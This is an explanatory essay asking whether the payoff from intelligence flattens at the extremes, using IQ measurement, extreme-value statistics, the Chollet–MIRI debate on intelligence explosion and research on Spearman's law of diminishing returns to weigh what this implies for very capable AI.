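# Does intelligence stop paying off at the extremes, and what would that mean for very capable AI?

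## What does the argument say?

Intelligence is the trait that most sets humans apart from other animals. Much of the worry about advanced AI is that a system as far above people in intelligence as people are above chimpanzees might control the world much as people do now. But the people who score highest on intelligence tests seldom run countries, companies or armies, and some writers conclude that even a very capable AI would excel at some things without dominating everywhere. The dispute draws on psychology, the statistics of extreme values and the record of AI systems so far.

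Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, drew on what many earlier definitions had in common to define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By this definition, presidents and billionaires should be among the most intelligent people alive, because they achieve a great many goals. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, noted that Stalin would hold the all-time record. But almost nobody believes this, and *Intelligence as privilege escalation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats it as uncontroversial that the most politically powerful people are not the smartest.

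Either the definition is wrong, or "smart" in that last sentence means something other than good at achieving goals. It mostly means what intelligence tests measure.

### What an intelligence test measures

A modern intelligence test is a set of short tasks, such as defining words, doing arithmetic, completing visual patterns, and repeating strings of digits forwards and backwards. The publisher first gives the test to a large group of people, called the norm sample, and then converts each later test-taker's raw total into a position relative to people of the same age. By convention, the average score is 100 and one standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of distance from the average, is 15 points. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130.

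An IQ score is therefore closer to a rank than to a quantity. Someone with a score of 150 ranks higher than someone with a score of 100, but does not have 50% more of anything. Talk of an AI whose IQ climbs from 200 to 400 to 800 has no clear meaning on this scale, because 400 would be 20 standard deviations above average, and no human population is large enough to have a rank that high.

A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures follow a straight-line relationship. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, people who are 2 SDs above average on one are, on average, 1 SD above average on the other. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation and a correlation of 0.3 for only 9 percent.

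The other term is the general factor, or g. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children's grades in seemingly unrelated school subjects all correlated positively, and psychologists have found the same pattern in mental tests ever since. The general factor is the statistical summary of those correlations. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in intelligence tests, and it predicts school results, job performance, income and longevity. It also doesn't depend much on the choice of tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large sample takes two different test batteries, the two g factors correlate highly.

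The cause of g is still unknown. The most common interpretation is that g reflects a real attribute of the person, which makes all their test scores rise or fall together. The rival interpretation is that g is a consequence of the scores, like a price index, which summarises many prices without causing any of them. If a single mechanism causes g, an AI developer who found it could raise every ability at once. But if g only summarises how human abilities overlap, an AI built differently might not have the same overlap.

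### Why scores above about 160 mean little

Test publishers have almost no one to compare a test-taker with at scores far above average. Riot IQ's *What does an IQ of 160 mean?*, a page from a company that sells tests, illustrates this with the most widely used adult test, the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which had a norm sample of 2,200 people. A score of 160 is 4 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, one person in 31,574 scores that high, so about 0.07 such people would be expected in the sample. For the children's version, Riot IQ's *What does an IQ of 165 mean?* reports that only 16 of the 2,200 children in the norm sample reached 150 on any of the test's composite scores.

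The adult test also stops at 160, so everyone at or above that level gets the same score. Warne (2012) describes an early case of this problem. Lewis Terman, who ran a famous study of gifted Californian children from 1921, gave a school achievement test meant for eighth-graders to 100 high-IQ pupils with an average age under ten. He could not have used gifted eighth-graders, because too many of them would have scored at or near the maximum. The maximum is a limit of the test, so reaching it is no evidence that a child has reached the limit of their own ability.

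Measurement error is also larger for very high scores, commonly two to four times as large as for scores near the average. Selecting children for high scores adds to the problem. Terman admitted children to his main group if they scored above 140. When his team retested 503 of them at high school age, their scores had fallen by 9 points on average. Luck probably explains part of the drop, because a child who scores that high has often had a good day and may not have another at the retest. Scores also vary between tests, even lower down the scale. In one norming study, one child scored 125, 110 and 105 on three reputable tests.

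### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Among people, abilities correlate only weakly in the upper tail, the small share of a population with the highest values of a trait.
2. Top scorers are therefore seldom top leaders, strategists or commanders.
3. So high measured intelligence does not bring power.
4. AI progress raises the measured kind of intelligence.
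5. So a very capable AI would not dominate everywhere at once.

Step 1 is mostly statistical. If two traits jointly follow a bell curve and their correlation is below 1, the chance that someone above a cutoff on one trait is also above it on the other falls towards zero as the cutoff rises. Statisticians call this tail independence. Whether real mental abilities follow the bell curve that far out is an empirical question.

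Step 2 is an empirical claim, and "seldom" needs a comparison. If nations chose 200 leaders at random, the expected number with a true IQ above 160 would be 0.006. If people above 160 were fifty times as likely as anyone else to reach the top, which would be an enormous advantage, the expected number would still be only about 0.3. We would probably see no such leader in office whether extreme intelligence helped greatly or did nothing. The observation that rulers are not the highest scorers is therefore very weak evidence about how a high score affects a person's chances.

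That weakness carries into step 3, a claim about cause and effect. Step 3 may be true, but it does not follow from step 2. A trait can help a great deal even if the winner is not the person with the most of it, because winning also takes other things and few people have very high levels of any one trait.

Step 4 is an empirical claim about how developers train AI systems and which tests those systems pass. The sceptics have a good point here. We can infer a person's other abilities from a high score on one task only because scores on different tasks correlate among humans. Computers repeat strings of digits better than any person, but this isn't evidence that they can do unrelated tasks, such as chairing a meeting.

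Step 5 rests on an analogy with people, and the good point about step 4 makes that analogy harder to defend. If test scores mean something different for a computer and human correlations don't carry over to machines, a sceptic can't assume that a computer's abilities will become less correlated at the top, as people's do.

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post on a newsletter about AI, uses a parody about "supersized machines" to challenge the last step in another way. Like intelligence, size has no single measure. It can mean height, volume or weight, and humans differ on all of them, but it would be silly to conclude that no machine could be larger than a person. The post also concedes that chimpanzees beat humans at some specific mental tasks, but points out that they survive because humans let them. A reader replied that systems attempting something really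 big would still run into trouble with the things they do badly. He did not think this removed the danger, but he expected the danger to look stranger than the usual picture of a machine that solves every problem smoothly.

### Three claims that the argument runs together

"Intelligence stops paying off at the extremes" can mean that the people with the most of one ability are rarely the people with the most of another. It can also mean that each further unit of ability adds less to the outcome than the one before, or that performance on a task has a limit that no amount of ability can exceed.

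The people who are best at two different things can be different people even when returns to ability are constant and ability has no ceiling. Suppose a school pays pupils £10 for each maths point and also ranks them on their essays. Maths and essay marks correlate at 0.5, and the maths exam never runs out of questions. The best mathematician will rarely be the best essayist, but the thousandth maths point still earns £10, the same as the first.

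Suppose the rules changed so that the maths and essay rankings agreed exactly and the prize grew by £100 whenever a pupil's points doubled. Going from 10 points to 20 would earn £100, and so would going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each extra point would add much less to the prize at high scores, but the prize would never stop growing, and the same child would come top in both maths and essays.

For the ceiling, keep the rankings identical, go back to £10 a point and cut the exam to 50 questions. Every point pays the same up to £500, and there the money ends. (A ceiling does bring returns down to zero for anyone who reaches it, so this case is independent of flattening only below the ceiling. But below it, returns can be as steep as one likes.)

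The three have different consequences for AI. Separation concerns only rank and implies nothing about absolute ability. A champion long jumper who would lose an Olympic sprint still outruns nearly everybody. Similarly, an AI system could be very uneven and still beat the best human even at the task it does worst. Flattening would mean that further capability brings little benefit, even in the field where a system is strongest. A ceiling would let people who are already near it stay roughly level with any machine, at least on that task.

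Unlike separation, flattening depends on the unit of measurement. In the school with the doubling prize, a teacher who counted doublings instead of points would find that each one earned the same £100. IQ points are units of rank, so a graph of achievement that bends when plotted against IQ may be straight on some other scale of ability. Evidence about separation is easier to interpret because stretching a scale doesn't change anyone's rank.

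### Chollet's version

François Chollet, who created the deep learning software library Keras, gave the best-known statement of the argument about very intelligent people in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a still better one, and so on until AI far exceeds human intelligence. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, responds to the essay nearly line by line.

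As MIRI reports it, Chollet reasoned that if the brain were the deciding factor in problem-solving ability, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems everyone else thought unsolvable and take over the world. He wrote that they don't, because intelligence depends on its situation. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had a small vocabulary, no writing and few intellectual challenges, and an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a smart contemporary. He added that the surrounding economy and culture put a hard limit on what any mind or program can accomplish. The essay therefore makes a flattening claim (exceptional intelligence brings no proportionally exceptional power) and a ceiling claim (context sets a hard limit), and the evidence from high-IQ people is relevant at most to the flattening claim.

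Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI answered that real-world problems are only a small and orderly part of all possible problems. Its example is an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule predicts heads on the next flip with probability (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1 in 6. This rule gains nothing on a fair coin, but it soon does well on a coin with any constant bias. A human, who can also spot alternating patterns, does well on more sequences. Some methods are more general than others in the real world, and the case for superhuman AI requires only that. This part of the reply seems decisive to me.

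On people with very high IQs, MIRI quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who answered only with the names von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. MIRI itself argued that humans vary too little for us to learn much from comparing them. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other brains or ten thousand times faster, and it is very unlikely to have had complex new machinery. If an adaptation needs ten parts and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand has all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination, so nearly all members of a species share whatever complex machinery it has. The failure of even the smartest chimpanzees to build a rocket does not limit what humans can do.

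MIRI's main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself for three days and ended far above every human player. No person could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the masters. The example refutes the general rule that the best humans are as capable as a mind can be. It is weaker evidence about gaining power, because Go has fixed rules and a program can practise it easily, while nobody can rehearse a coup or an election thousands of times against real opponents. MIRI asked anyone who believes in a special case of the rule to spell it out. A fair candidate is that the rule holds for skills that require slow, difficult practice with other people.

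### Runners, jumpers and IQs near 200

A popular version of the argument, found on blogs, starts with an analogy to sport. In a mixed crowd, the better runners are mostly also the better jumpers. This pattern breaks down among world-class athletes, because the best runners have specialised in running and the best jumpers in jumping. The argument applies the same reasoning to test puzzles and general thinking, and concludes that the very highest scorers will be puzzle specialists rather than the best general thinkers. It does not claim that the benefits of intelligence level off or reach a ceiling.

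The supporting evidence is a list of people with reported IQs near 200. Christopher Langan, at 195 to 210, worked a series of labouring jobs and devised a theory that he says proves the existence of God. Richard Rosner, at about 190, wrote for television quiz shows. Michael Kearney started college at six. Nathan Leopold helped to plan a murder for months, but the police caught him.

But nobody can measure such scores. With an SD of 15 points, a true IQ of 200 is 6.67 SDs above average, which a normal distribution puts at about one person in 76 billion. The expected number among the eight billion people now alive is about 0.1, yet the list has several. Some scores this high probably come from other scales. Early tests divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like a twelve-year-old scored 200. Raymond Cattell's test used an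 SD of 24 points, on which 200 corresponds to about 162 on the usual scale.

The list is also skewed by how people get onto it. It includes people who are famous for their IQ and leaves out brilliant scientists and ministers, who are famous for something else. It therefore can't show what usually becomes of the most intelligent people. Finding that out requires following a large group chosen in childhood, before their careers began. These problems don't affect the comparison with runners and jumpers, which relies only on measured times and distances.

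## Why do the people at the top of one ranking rarely top another?

The best runner and the best jumper would usually be different people even if no athlete specialised. Gregory Lewis found the same pattern in many other places in his essay *Why the tails come apart*. The average NBA basketball player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record weren't the best players of their time. Lewis put the very richest people at 3 to 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, without giving a source. Even at 4 standard deviations, the richest man in America would only be among the country's smartest tens of thousands.

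Lewis first considered whether too much of a useful trait can do harm. Very tall players may be less agile, someone who works mostly on their serve may neglect the rest of the game, and extreme intelligence might bring a higher risk of mental illness. If this explained every case, the fact that different people top different rankings would be evidence that extra ability stops helping or even hurts. Lewis guessed that such trade-offs are common, but he doubted that they explain every case, such as why the tallest people aren't the heaviest or why the smartest parents don't have the smartest children. His general explanation requires only that the correlation between the two traits is below 1.

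### A cloud with a rounded end

If two traits correlate positively, a scatter plot of a few thousand people, with one trait on each axis in standard deviations, forms a tilted oval. The oval is narrow when the correlation is strong and nearly round when it is weak, but its far end is always rounded. The rightmost dot, the person with the most of the first trait, is therefore a little lower than the highest dot, the person with the most of the second.

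Suppose the two traits jointly follow a bell curve, and consider the oval that reaches 4 SDs to the right. With a correlation of r = 0.5, its rightmost point is only 2 SDs up, and its highest point is 4 SDs up but only 2 SDs to the right. With r = 0.9, the rightmost point is 3.6 SDs up. The rightmost and highest points coincide only at r = 1, when the oval collapses into a line.

One of Lewis's scatter plots compares the speed of baseballs as they leave the pitcher's hand with their speed as they cross the plate. Although each ball's two speeds were measured only a moment apart, the fastest balls out of the hand weren't the fastest at the plate. Small samples can hide this effect, because the plot needs many dots to show its rounded end, and it needs more when the correlation is tighter.

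### Ten people at +4 SD against 500 at +3 SD

The oval shows that the people who top one ranking rarely top the other. To explain why, Lewis used a toy model in which wealth depends on just two traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. The traits count equally, are independent of each other and follow bell curves. He also assumed there were no trade-offs, so more intelligence always makes a person richer, other things equal.

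In a population with ten people at +4 SD in intelligence, those ten are on average no more conscientious than anyone else, because the traits are independent. Probably none of them reaches +2 SD in conscientiousness (the expected number is 0.23). The same population has about 500 people at +3 SD in intelligence by Lewis's count, though the bell curve gives nearer 430. Among 500 people, about 11 should be above +2 SD in conscientiousness. Each of those 11 has a total above 5, higher than the total of 4 for someone at +4 SD in intelligence with average conscientiousness.

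The best of each group are closer, but the best of the larger group usually has the higher total. The most conscientious of ten people is at about +1.5 SD on average, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of 500 is at about +3 SD, for a total of 6.

Any one person is still much better off at +4 SD. Someone at that level has a 2.3 percent chance of reaching a total of 6, compared with about 0.14 percent for someone at +3 SD, so the smarter person is about 17 times as likely to do so. The group at +3 SD produces more of the very rich only because it has fifty times as many people.

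Lewis concluded from this that the charity that looks best on good evidence probably isn't the very best, but is still the best bet, because nobody knows which of the others is better. For the same reason, someone who knows only the heights of two strangers should bet that the 6-foot-11 one is better at basketball than the 6-foot-4 one.

### How much of a lead carries over

Lewis also gave a geometric version of the argument, but it contains a mistake that changes the numbers. A list of how far each person in a group is above or below the average on the first trait can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per person. The second trait gives another arrow. The cosine of the angle between the arrows equals the correlation r because both are calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the lengths of both arrows.

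Lewis wrote that the cosine equals r squared. He matched an r squared of 0.5 to an angle of 60 degrees and concluded that someone at +4 SD on one measure should be at +2 SD on the other. But the cosine equals r, so an angle of 60 degrees means that r is 0.5, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation, not half as Lewis wrote. If r squared is 0.5, then r is 0.71, the angle is 45 degrees, and +4 SD predicts about +2.8 SD. This correction moves the predicted rank from about the top one in 44 people to about the top one in 430.

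The slip doesn't affect his main point. The predicted score on the second measure is r times the score on the first, so the gap between the two widens as the first score gets further from the average. With r = 0.5, the gap is 1 SD for a person at +2 SD and 2 SDs for a person at +4 SD. Each extra SD on the first measure still adds half an SD to the prediction, at the top of the scale as much as in the middle, so the widening gap is not a sign of diminishing returns.

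### How fast the overlap shrinks

Statisticians measure overlap at the extremes with the tail-dependence coefficient. Set a cutoff on each of two traits, X and Y, so that the same share of people is above each cutoff. Among those above the X cutoff, find the share who are also above the Y cutoff. Then keep raising both cutoffs together. The coefficient, usually written λ, is the value that this share approaches:

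λ = limit of P(Y above its cutoff | X above its cutoff), as the cutoffs rise

Tail independence means that λ is zero. If λ were 0.3, about 30 percent of the people at the very top of one ranking would also be at the very top of the other, however strict the definition of "top". In *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, a paper on simultaneous extremes in financial markets, Malevergne and Sornette report that any joint normal distribution (the bell curve) with r below 1 is tail independent. Statisticians usually credit this result to Sibuya's *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (1960).

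The reason is that the people at a high cutoff on X have further to go on Y as the cutoff rises. With r = 0.5, someone exactly at the top 1 percent cutoff on X, which is +2.33 SD, has a predicted Y of +1.16 SD. To reach the same cutoff on Y, this person needs another 1.16 SDs from everything that X doesn't predict, and about 9 percent of such people get it. At the one-in-a-million cutoff, +4.75 SD, the missing part is 2.38 SDs, and only 0.3 percent get it. People who are well above the cutoff on X have better chances, so the figures for everyone above it are somewhat higher:

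| Cutoff on both traits | r = 0.5: share also above on Y | Compared with chance | r = 0.8: share also above on Y | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 32% | 3 times | 56% | 6 times |
| Top 1% | 13% | 13 times | 38% | 38 times |
| Top 0.1% | 5.4% | 54 times | 26% | 260 times |
| One in a million | 0.45% | about 4,500 times | 10% | about 100,000 times |

As the cutoff rises, the share of people at the top of one ranking who also top the other shrinks, but it becomes a larger multiple of what chance would produce. Among eight billion people, 8,000 are at the one-in-a-million level on X. With r = 0.5, about 36 of them are also at that level on Y, so more than 99 percent of the people at the top of one ranking are missing from the top of the other. Still, 36 is far more than the 0.008 expected if the traits were unrelated.

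A second coefficient in Malevergne and Sornette's paper measures how fast the overlap shrinks as the cutoffs rise. If p is the share of people above each cutoff and r is the correlation between the traits, the overlap is roughly proportional to p raised to the power (1 − r)/(1 + r). With r = 0.5 the power is 1/3, so making the cutoffs a thousand times more selective reduces the overlap about tenfold. With r = 0.8 the power is 1/9, and the same change reduces the overlap by a little more than half. If the traits were unrelated, the overlap would shrink a thousandfold.

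A stricter test is whether the same individual comes first in both rankings. In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2016) simulated how often this happens. For an even chance that one person tops both lists, the correlation must be about 0.78 in a group of 10 and about 0.91 in a group of 100. Few pairs of human traits correlate that strongly. Gwern concluded that if the best person at A isn't the best at B, that is no reason to think A doesn't matter for B, because even a correlation of 0.9999 will produce different winners in a large enough group.

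Gwern overstated one point, writing that a correlation helps less as the group grows, until the chance that one person tops both rankings is 1/n, as it would be by luck alone among n people. Gwern's own simulation suggests the opposite. At a correlation of about 0.25, the chance is 0.58 in a group of two, where luck gives 0.5, and 0.111 in a group of twenty, where luck gives 0.05. The chance falls as the group grows, but its ratio to luck rises from 1.16 to 2.2.

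Someone who tops one ranking can be very good at something else without coming first in it. The best of a million people on X scores about +4.9 SD on average. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, that person's predicted score on Y is about +2.4 SD. Around 7,500 of the million score higher than that, so the top scorer on X almost never comes first on Y. But the predicted score is still in the top 1 percent, and the chance that the top scorer on X is below average on Y is only about 3 in 1,000.

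As in the example of the school prizes, the weak overlap in the upper tail can occur without diminishing returns or a ceiling. The expected score on Y rises by the same amount for each SD of X, and the normal distribution has no maximum on either trait. The overlap, which is step 1 of the sceptical argument, is therefore not evidence of diminishing returns or a ceiling.

### Inside the top 1 percent

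A related problem, restriction of range, can mislead researchers who study only outstanding people. Suppose X and Y correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, and a researcher recruits only people in the top 1 percent on X. Most of them score just above the cutoff. Their average is +2.67 SD, about a third of an SD above the cutoff, and the SD of their X scores is only 0.31. The scatter in Y that X doesn't predict is still 0.87 SD, as large as in the whole population. The correlation depends on how much X varies relative to that scatter, so it is lower in this group.

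Malevergne and Sornette give the formula. If V is the variance of X in the selected group (the square of its SD), with the variance in the whole population set at 1, then

r in the group = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/V)

In the top 1 percent, V is about 0.097, so a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population falls to about 0.18, and a correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.38. When the population correlation is 0.8, X accounts for 64 percent of the variation in Y across the population but only about 15 percent within the top 1 percent. Among the top one in a million, a correlation of 0.5 would fall to roughly 0.1.

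The slope is the same inside the elite group as in the whole population. A person who is 1 population SD higher on X is still half an SD higher on Y on average. The correlation is low only because few people in the group differ on X by anything like 1 SD. A researcher who wants to know whether more ability still helps at the top should therefore look at the slope, since the correlation would fall even if every gain in ability helped equally.

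Small studies make the problem worse. At the usual threshold of statistical significance, a study needs about 30 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. To detect 0.18 it needs about 240, and few studies of grandmasters or Olympic athletes can recruit that many. A real relationship could easily go undetected in smaller samples. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, applied this objection to prominent claims that differences in cognitive or physical ability are unrelated to differences in skill among experts.

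Selecting people on several traits at once can weaken the correlation between those traits or even reverse it. The blogger Beren wondered why the smartest people he met so often seemed lazy, although research finds no such pattern in the general population. He simulated 100,000 people with two traits that correlate at 0.5. Among those more than 2 standard deviations above the mean on both traits, the correlation fell to about 0.13. When he instead selected people whose average across the two traits was at least 2 standard deviations above the mean, so that a high score on one could make up for a lower score on the other, the correlation was about −0.54.

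The negative correlation comes entirely from the selection. People who only just reach a required total must have less of one trait if they have more of the other, and most of those selected have only just reached it. An elite university that admits students on marks, which reflect both talent and hard work, could therefore seem full of lazy geniuses and less talented hard workers, even if talent and hard work are positively correlated in the population. Beren noted that the correlations he had noticed in such places were much weaker than his simulation predicted, so real selection is probably less strict or messier than in the simulation. Impressions of successful people, including heads of government, also come from a group selected in some such way.

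### What the bell curve assumes

The overlap figures all assume that the two traits follow a joint normal distribution. This assumes more than a bell curve for each trait, which test publishers can produce just by converting ranks into IQ points. As *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* explains, tail dependence, the tendency of two variables to be extreme together, doesn't depend on the shape of either variable's own distribution.

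A joint normal distribution tends to arise when each trait is the sum of many small influences. Lewis acknowledged in a note that his oval depends on something like this, though he thought a weaker condition would be enough. The assumption is plausible for height and perhaps for many mental abilities, but less so for wealth or fame, where a single lucky event can outweigh everything else.

The usual contrast is the Student t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has far more extreme values. One way to produce a pair of t-distributed traits is to draw two correlated values from a normal distribution and multiply both by the same random number. That number is usually close to 1 but occasionally very large, and when it is very large, both traits tend to become extreme together. The tail-dependence coefficient is then

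λ = 2 × P(T > √(ν + 1) × √((1 − r)/(1 + r)))

where ν, the degrees of freedom, is lower the heavier the tails, and T follows a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With r = 0.5 and ν = 4, λ is about 0.25. However strict the cutoff, about a quarter of the people above it on one trait are also above it on the other, whereas the normal distribution gives 0.45 percent at one in a million and less beyond that. The traits don't even need to correlate. *Selected Methods for non-Gaussian Data Analysis* (2018) gives an example with zero correlation and ν = 1 in which extremes still coincide, and the formula puts λ there at about 0.29.

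The standard real example comes from financial markets. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 percent, and every company in it lost value. Many share prices that move fairly independently on an ordinary day fell together because the same panic hit them all. *Copula-based Specification of vector MEMs* (2016) gives this kind of shared shock as the reason financial series often show tail dependence. *Second-order expansions for maxima of dynamic bivariate normal copulas* (2017) warns that the normal assumption may lead risk managers to underestimate the probability of extreme losses.

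Malevergne and Sornette worked out when a shared cause makes extreme values occur together. In their simplest model, an outcome equals a constant times one cause, plus the effect of everything else. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common in it than in a bell curve.

If the cause has a heavier tail than everything else combined, λ is 1, because every truly extreme outcome comes from an extreme value of the cause. If the two tails are equally heavy, λ is between 0 and 1 and depends strongly on the correlation. For t distributions with ν = 4, a correlation of 0.5 gives λ = 0.1, and a correlation of 0.8 gives about 0.76. If everything else has the heavier tail, λ is 0. It is also 0 if the cause follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of everything else.

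Suppose intelligence follows a bell curve and luck in business is heavy-tailed. The richest people would then be the luckiest, and we could infer almost nothing about their intelligence from their wealth. Yet an extra standard deviation of intelligence would still add as much money at the top as anywhere else. The tops of the wealth and intelligence rankings would overlap even less than in the table, again without any diminishing returns.

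Success that breeds success makes it more likely that the same people top more than one ranking. A first business success may bring money and contacts that help in politics, and political office may then help the business. Each gain multiplies the next, and the accumulated advantage helps both careers, much like the shared multiplier behind the t distribution. The lists of the richest and the most powerful could then overlap far more than the table suggests, even if the abilities that first brought success follow a joint normal distribution and few people are at the top in both. That overlap would come from the accumulated advantage, not from any one trait.

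Data seldom settle which of these models is right. Malevergne and Sornette knew of no reliable way to estimate λ. Counting the people above higher and higher cutoffs fails because too few people remain. Methods that smooth the data always give a λ of zero. Fitting a chosen distribution determines the answer in advance, because the normal gives a λ of zero and the t does not. Malevergne and Sornette preferred to estimate λ from the separate distributions alone, but this works only if the model of one cause plus everything else is correct. For mental abilities, it is more practical to measure the overlap at levels where researchers can still find enough people, such as the top 1 percent or the top one in 10,000.

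## Do mental abilities separate among the most able?

The overlap table uses the same correlation for everyone, from the weakest pupils to the strongest. Spearman, who first described g, came to doubt that the correlation is the same at every level. In *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025) recount that he compared children with special educational needs to other children and found that test scores correlated less among the children without such needs. Psychologists now call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the hypothesis that mental tests correlate less among high scorers than among low scorers because g has less influence on high scorers' results. If it holds, the table overstates how often the same people are at the top of two rankings.

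Spearman's law is easy to confuse with tail independence, which appears even when g is equally strong at every level. Tail independence works the same way at both ends of the scale. In a large school, the best speller is seldom the best at arithmetic, and the worst speller is seldom the worst at it. Spearman's law predicts a difference between the two ends, so researchers can test it by comparing a high-scoring group with a group equally far below average. Restriction of range lowers the correlation in both groups. If scores follow a bell curve, it lowers both correlations by the same amount, so any difference between them needs another explanation.

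### Correlations from the bottom to the top

Modern interest in the law owes much to Detterman and Daniel, who in 1989 reanalysed the norm samples of the Wechsler tests. They sorted people into five bands by their score on a single subtest and averaged the correlations among the subtests within each band. (Sorting by total score would have lowered the correlations by itself, as in Beren's simulation of lazy geniuses.) Lynn examined Scottish children in similar bands in 1992. Deary, Egan and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the Differentiation Hypothesis*, give the averages from both studies:

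| IQ band | Adult test | Children's test | Scottish children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 78 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 78–92 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 93–107 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 108–122 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Above 122 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The top and bottom bands are equally far from the average, so their narrowness can't explain the gap between 0.56 and 0.26. But most of the fall happens in the lower half of the scale, and the correlation rises slightly from the fourth band to the fifth in all three samples. These figures are better evidence that abilities are unusually closely correlated among people with very low scores than that they keep separating towards the top. The top band also covers about 7 percent of the population and has an average IQ of about 129, far below 160.

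Detterman and Daniel adjusted their correlations for differences in spread between the bands. Deary and colleagues objected that this assumes the same relationship across the whole range, which is the point in dispute. Instead, from 10,535 Irish pupils who had taken eight aptitude tests, they selected groups centred near IQ 90 and IQ 110 with the same spread of scores. They used one test to choose the groups, analysed the other seven, and repeated this for each of the eight. On average, g accounted for about 50 percent of the variance in the weaker groups and 48 percent in the stronger ones.

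The results behind that average varied a lot. When pupils were grouped by verbal reasoning, the average correlation was 0.34 among the weaker pupils and 0.26 among the stronger. When they were grouped by abstract reasoning, the stronger pupils had the higher correlations. Deary and colleagues argued for leaving abstract reasoning out because only 303 pupils fitted the stronger groups, compared with 1,164 for the weaker. The argument is reasonable, but they offered it to explain a result they already had.

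Large collections of studies mostly support Spearman. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) pooled 408 studies published over a century and found that correlations between tests fall as ability rises. So do g loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on g. The effect stayed nearly constant over that period. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review limited to methodologically sound work, covered 51 studies with 264,300 participants and also mostly supported the law. There are exceptions. *Are correlations between cognitive abilities highest in low-IQ groups during childhood?* (Facon, 2004), for example, found no significant difference in correlations between lower- and higher-IQ groups of French children aged four to nine.

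### How a test can imitate the law

Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, argued that most of these studies share a flaw, which would make their century of agreement less reassuring. Most researchers had split their samples into high and low scorers and compared the two groups. That comparison is fair only if the tests work the same way at both ends, and many don't. A hard test has a positive skew, with many low scores and a long tail of high ones, while an easy test has a negative skew.

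In simulations by Murray and colleagues, positively skewed tests produced the pattern Spearman described and negatively skewed tests produced the reverse, even though the structure of ability behind the scores did not change. The skew needed was small enough that most researchers would have ignored it. The result broadly held in real data from a study of twins reared apart.

In *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, Arden and Plomin (2007) dealt with skew by forcing the scores into a bell shape before splitting their sample of British twins, who were tested at seven, nine and ten. The first component, the usual stand-in for g, still explained more of the variance in the low-scoring half at every age, but most of the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

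Correlations among low scorers can be misleadingly high even when scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. Some children take a test while ill, bored or struggling with the language, and do badly on every part of it. They end up among the low scorers and raise the correlations there, even though their abilities may be as uneven as anyone's. In *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, Sorjonen and Melin (2020) showed by simulation that this can imitate the law, even under the newer methods meant to replace splitting.

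### Fitting a curve instead of splitting the sample

The newer methods keep everyone in one group and estimate how the influence of g changes along the scale. In the commonest version, the researcher fits an equation like this to each test:

test score = a × g + b × g² + everything else

If b is zero, each extra unit of g adds the same amount to the score at every level. If b is negative, g adds less at higher levels, as Spearman's law predicts. With this method, researchers don't have to choose a cutoff or risk mistaking a group's narrow range of ability for a weak relationship. Tucker-Drob (2009) fitted models of this kind to data from 6,273 people aged 4 to 101, selected to represent the US population, and the results consistently supported the law.

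If b is negative, scores flatten as g rises. Each further unit of g adds less to the score, so whatever is specific to the test makes up more of the difference between able people. But abilities can also separate without flattening, and *Modeling ability differentiation in the second-order factor model* (2011) describes two ways this could happen. The part of each score that g doesn't explain may vary more among able people, or g itself may vary less at the top than at the bottom. In the first case, an extra unit of g would still add as much at the top as anywhere else. A sceptic who wants to show that intelligence stops helping therefore needs evidence of flattening, not just separation. That evidence varies between datasets. Murray and colleagues found no flattening in their skewed data, and *Modeling differentiation of cognitive abilities within the higher-order factor model* (2010) reports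 only weak evidence for the law in any form.

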